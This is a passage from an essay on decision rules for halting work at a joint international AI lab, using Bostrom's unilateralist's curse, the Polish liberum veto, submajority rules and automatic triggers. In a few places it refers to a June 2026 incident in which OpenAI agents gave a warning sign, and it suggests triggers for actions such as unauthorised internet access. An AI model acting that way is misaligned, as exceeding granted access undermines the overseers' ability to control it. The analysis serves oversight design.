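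One suggested remedy is a majority vote, which follows the middle estimate instead of the most extreme one. This works best when mistakes in both directions are equally harmful. If missing a real danger is much worse than pausing for nothing, the lab should set a lower threshold for halting and accept more false alarms.

Bostrom and his co-authors also raise an objection to their own advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. If a group already leans too far against acting alone, the curse may bring it closer to the right amount of action. AI developers may lean too far against halting. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had a genuine warning and advised against stopping the test. One case can't establish how strong this tendency is, but it is a reason to consider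 more than false alarms when setting the halting threshold.

### Threats to halt

A member may also threaten a halt that it doesn't think is necessary. Suppose, again for illustration, that any one member can order a month's pause and that each member would lose 10 units from it. The other eight would lose 80 units in total, so they might give up nearly that much in chips or revenue to prevent the pause. The member making the threat would also lose 10 units by carrying it out, but a government with no AI industry might lose much less, which makes its threat easier to believe. This member can interrupt work that the others already rely on, whereas a hold-out in a deployment vote delays a benefit the lab doesn't have yet.

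If a halt takes four votes, four members have to threaten it together, and the other five can defeat the threat by winning over one of them. An outside rival that wanted to slow the lab down would likewise have to bribe four governments instead of one. The kill switches in Forethought's plan would make threats much easier if a single founder could use them.

The best-known historical example of this danger is the *liberum veto* (Latin for "free veto") in the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. It let a single deputy end a session of the Sejm, the Commonwealth's parliament, and cancel every law the session had passed. Ordinary sessions took place every two years, so one objection could delay legislation for a long time.

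On 9 March 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy in the Sejm, Poland's parliament, objected to extending the session and walked out. According to Choińska-Mika, in *Liberum veto i polski parlamentaryzm*, the chamber took some time to notice. Czapliński (1970), in *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*, counts this as the first time a single deputy's veto broke off a Sejm. But Siciński had opposed only the extension, and no deputy ended a session before its legal time had run out until 1669.

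After that, most Sejms failed. Lukowski (1985), in *Towards Partition*, cites an earlier historian's count that only 12 of the 37 Sejms that met between 1697 and 1762 passed any laws. Of the 25 that failed, 16 were formally vetoed by deputies, and the other nine failed because of filibusters or procedural difficulties. Under Augustus III, who reigned for 30 years, only the Sejm of 1736 passed any laws. Lukowski blames the veto, "real or threatened", for most of these failures, so the count of formal vetoes probably understates its effect.

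Foreign powers also found the veto useful. Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, describes how Russia, with help from Prussia, protected it because fruitless sessions prevented reform. The Commonwealth's neighbours bribed deputies to break up sessions. The Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791, at a session organised as a confederation, a form of assembly in which the veto didn't apply. Two years later, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, another Sejm accepted the second partition of the country.

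Historians disagree about how much of this the veto caused. Władysław Konopczyński condemned it in 1918 as an anachronism, and Polish schools taught his view for a century, though later scholars softened it. In a book first published in 2018, Michał Dankowski argues that the real problem was the nobility's lack of political awareness. Lewandowska-Malec objects in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto. Chluba czy przekleństwo?* (2025) that he never properly examines why nobles came to see the veto as the strongest guarantee of free speech. Lukowski thinks the veto could be so widely effective only because the great noble families were evenly matched.

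Czapliński partly defends the veto. The king could win over many deputies with land, money and honorary offices, so under majority voting he could usually have bought a majority, and the veto protected the nobles from that. Smaller members of a joint AI lab might want the power to halt for the same reason if one government could easily assemble a majority.

Czapliński also shows that the principle of unanimity did much less damage at first. Between 1572 and 1652, only 11 of 69 Sejms ended without passing any laws. In 1611 the Sejm crossed out the laws that somebody opposed and kept the other 140. A single objection became far more powerful once it cancelled all of a session's laws. Lewandowska-Malec describes other ways the earlier Sejms coped with dissent. They postponed disputes to the next session, ignored threats to leave, and sometimes passed laws that applied only in the districts whose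 deputies had agreed.

A joint lab could copy two of these arrangements. A vote to halt should stop only the training run or model that members are worried about, so that nobody can threaten all the lab's work at once. A member worried mainly about its own territory could have the right to switch a model off there without stopping it elsewhere.

### When opposite orders both pass

Low thresholds can also let opposed groups win at the same time, as when four members vote to deploy a model and four others vote to withdraw it. This is one reason to expect a kink in the decision-cost curve at a threshold of one half, as Mueller drew it.

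Mueller's point concerns a single threshold for all decisions. If starting and halting have different thresholds, their sum matters. Let $s$ be the number of votes needed to start or restart work, $h$ the number needed to halt it, and $n$ the number of members. After $h$ members have voted to halt, $n-h$ members remain. They can restart the work by themselves if $n-h$ is at least $s$. To prevent this, $n-h$ must be smaller than $s$, which gives

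$$s+h>n$$

Any group that can start work must then share at least $s+h-n$ members with any group that can halt it, so at least that many members must change their minds to reverse a decision. When the two thresholds are equal, the condition requires more than half the votes, which makes a simple majority the lowest single threshold that avoids contradictions.

Suppose starting takes seven of nine votes and a halt takes two. The two thresholds add up to nine, so after two members order a halt, the other seven can restart the work at once, and the two can then halt it again. Bostrom and his co-authors warn of such a costly tug-of-war between people who disagree about a reversible action. If a halt takes three votes, the thresholds add up to ten, and the six remaining members are too few to restart the work while the three stay united.

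The condition therefore prevents contradictory orders by giving those who called the halt a veto over restarting. No choice of thresholds avoids both contradictory orders and a veto, because the remaining members either have enough votes to restart or they don't. The veto is a more serious problem when a smaller group can order a halt. If restarting takes seven votes and halting takes three, a third of the members can keep the lab closed indefinitely.

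Whether a halt lasts depends on how many votes it takes to restart, even if the original start needed more. If resuming training takes only a simple majority, as it probably would under Forethought's plan, five members can restart it, so a halt needs at least five supporters to last. Lowering the halting threshold to four would achieve little unless the treaty also raised the restarting threshold to six.

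The same condition applies when votes are unequal, so the shares of the vote needed to redeploy a model and to withdraw it must add up to more than 100 per cent. A lab that required two-thirds of the votes to redeploy a model and 25 per cent to withdraw it would not meet this condition, because the remaining 75 per cent could redeploy it immediately. The lab would have to require more than a third of the votes to withdraw the model.

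Both thresholds must also be fractions of the whole membership. Suppose four of nine members order a halt, and restarting takes two-thirds of those present. If two of the four miss the next meeting, the five who opposed the halt are more than two-thirds of the seven present and can vote to restart.

### What a minority should be able to force

The US Supreme Court's thresholds fail this condition. Four justices can decide to hear a case, but according to *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025), a chapter on American constitutional practice, a majority can dismiss any case at any time, even if the other four object. Dougherty and colleagues, by contrast, describe the five as unable to reverse the decision to hear it. The two thresholds add up to only nine, the number of justices. The arrangement works because the majority ordinarily lets the case go through full written and oral argument.

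In *Submajority Rules* (2005), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule uses this as one example of a submajority rule, which lets a minority change the status quo instead of only blocking change. He defends such rules against the objection that a majority will reverse the minority's decision. One answer is that other rules and customs can protect the decision, as they do at the Supreme Court. Another is to use submajority rules only for decisions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as making information public.

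Vermeule's main argument for submajority rules is that they let a minority make the majority answer publicly for its choices. One-fifth of the members present in either house of Congress can demand a recorded vote, and sixteen senators can petition for a vote to end debate. On certain congressional committees, a minority of members can require the executive branch to hand over information. Many international organisations let a set minority of members call an emergency session.

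In most of these examples, the minority controls the agenda or obtains information, while the majority still decides. These examples therefore support letting a few governments force a vote on halting more than letting those governments halt the lab themselves. A joint lab could allow any one member to see its incident records and any two to call an emergency meeting. Members would find it hard to use these powers for extortion, because threatening to call a meeting gives them little leverage. OpenAI's alert in June 2026 might have led to a halt if a worried member could have obtained the agents' messages and shown them to the others.

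Even a two-vote halt that seven members can reverse has some value on this view, because the seven must look at the evidence and vote to continue, and the lab has a record of who took the risk. To avoid an endless cycle of halts and reversals, the treaty would have to prevent the same two members from ordering another halt on the same evidence.

### Halts that expire

Setting an expiry date for each halt reduces the harm from a mistaken or malicious one by limiting how long it lasts. If a member who opposed a halt loses 10 units a month and the halt expires after one month, that member loses 10 units instead of an amount with no set limit. Expiry also makes the threat of a halt less powerful. But members who supported the halt bear an external cost if work resumes while the danger remains, and renewal votes add to decision costs.

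Expiry has little effect if a renewal needs no more votes than the original halt, because the same four members can renew it every month. A rising threshold solves this. Under the scale suggested earlier, a halt needs four votes for the first month, five for the second and third, and seven after that, so four members could stop the lab for only one month. If they called a new halt on the same grounds, the treaty would also have to count it as a renewal. Otherwise they could let the first halt lapse and immediately call another.

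The rising scale also ends some justified halts. Suppose each member has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a justified halt and decides afresh each month. The halt has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into a fourth month if every renewal needs four votes, but a 37 per cent chance under the rising scale. Most of the difference comes from the jump to seven votes, so a lab that expects investigations to last longer than three months should delay that jump or make it smaller.

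A high renewal threshold also lets a different minority end the halt. If renewal takes seven votes, any three members can block it by withholding their support, perhaps because they profit from the work or want payment for their votes. Expiry therefore protects members from each other's false alarms but weakens their protection against a dangerous restart.

One real halt ended with a planned review instead of on a fixed date. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for continuing. Bostrom and colleagues cite the moratorium as a way of lifting the unilateralist's curse. But the scientists decided by consensus, so it is weak evidence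 of how well a halt imposed by a minority would hold.

### Halts that need no vote

An automatic trigger stops work when a measurable event occurs, whatever the members want at the time. Forethought has proposed one for a separate international convention, not for its joint lab. When AI crosses defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems that rapidly accelerating AI progress would create. Forethought thinks this could be feasible if countries agreed quickly enough, but it is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work.

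A joint lab with a similar trigger would avoid almost all the decision costs of starting a pause. No member would have to find three allies while a danger grew, and nobody could demand a payment for not calling the pause. Members would bargain earlier, when they chose the trigger. They would know less then about which of them a pause would hurt, so by Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning they should find it easier to agree on a rule that suits everyone.

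Whether a trigger reduces external costs depends on how good its test is. A test set too low causes a false alarm even if every member can see that the model is harmless, while one set too high or aimed at the wrong ability lets a dangerous run continue. A capability threshold might not have stopped OpenAI's agents in June 2026, because the warning sign was something the agents had done, not a test score. A lab could add triggers for actions such as unauthorised internet access, but no list will cover every danger, so members would still need a way to order a halt themselves.

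Triggers can also produce contradictory decisions if members can override them too easily. If five of nine votes can cancel an automatic pause, the trigger gives little protection against a majority in a hurry. If cancelling takes all nine votes, each member can hold out for better terms until the month is over. A fixed end date makes a high threshold for cancelling easier to accept, because the pause will end soon anyway.

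### Making the caller pay

The treaty could also charge members for the halts they call, much as Buchanan and Tullock suggest charging for public services. A government that orders a month's pause is like the residents in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* who order road repairs largely at their neighbours' expense. If the pause costs each of the nine members 10 units, the lab loses 90, but the government that ordered the pause bears only a ninth of that.

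Charging the government for the other 80 units would discourage halts that benefit only the caller. It would make most extortion unprofitable, unless an outside rival paid the charge. If the other members received the money, their external costs would also fall.

But a full charge would also prevent good halts, because the benefits of a halt are shared too. Suppose a pause would save every member from a loss of 40 units. It is worth 360 units to the lab and costs 90, so the lab should pause. If the member who calls it must pay all 90 to save itself 40, it will keep quiet and hope somebody else acts.

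The unilateralist's curse doesn't depend on selfishness, and a charge does less to prevent honest mistakes because a government that sincerely believes a catastrophe is near will pay almost anything to prevent it. A deposit would suit the lab better. The government calling the halt would get its money back if an independent review found that it had reasonable grounds, even if the danger turned out not to be real. Reviews would add to decision costs, and members would have to agree on who should carry them out. The deposit would also have to depend on each member's means, because a sum that the United States would hardly notice could stop New Zealand from calling a halt.
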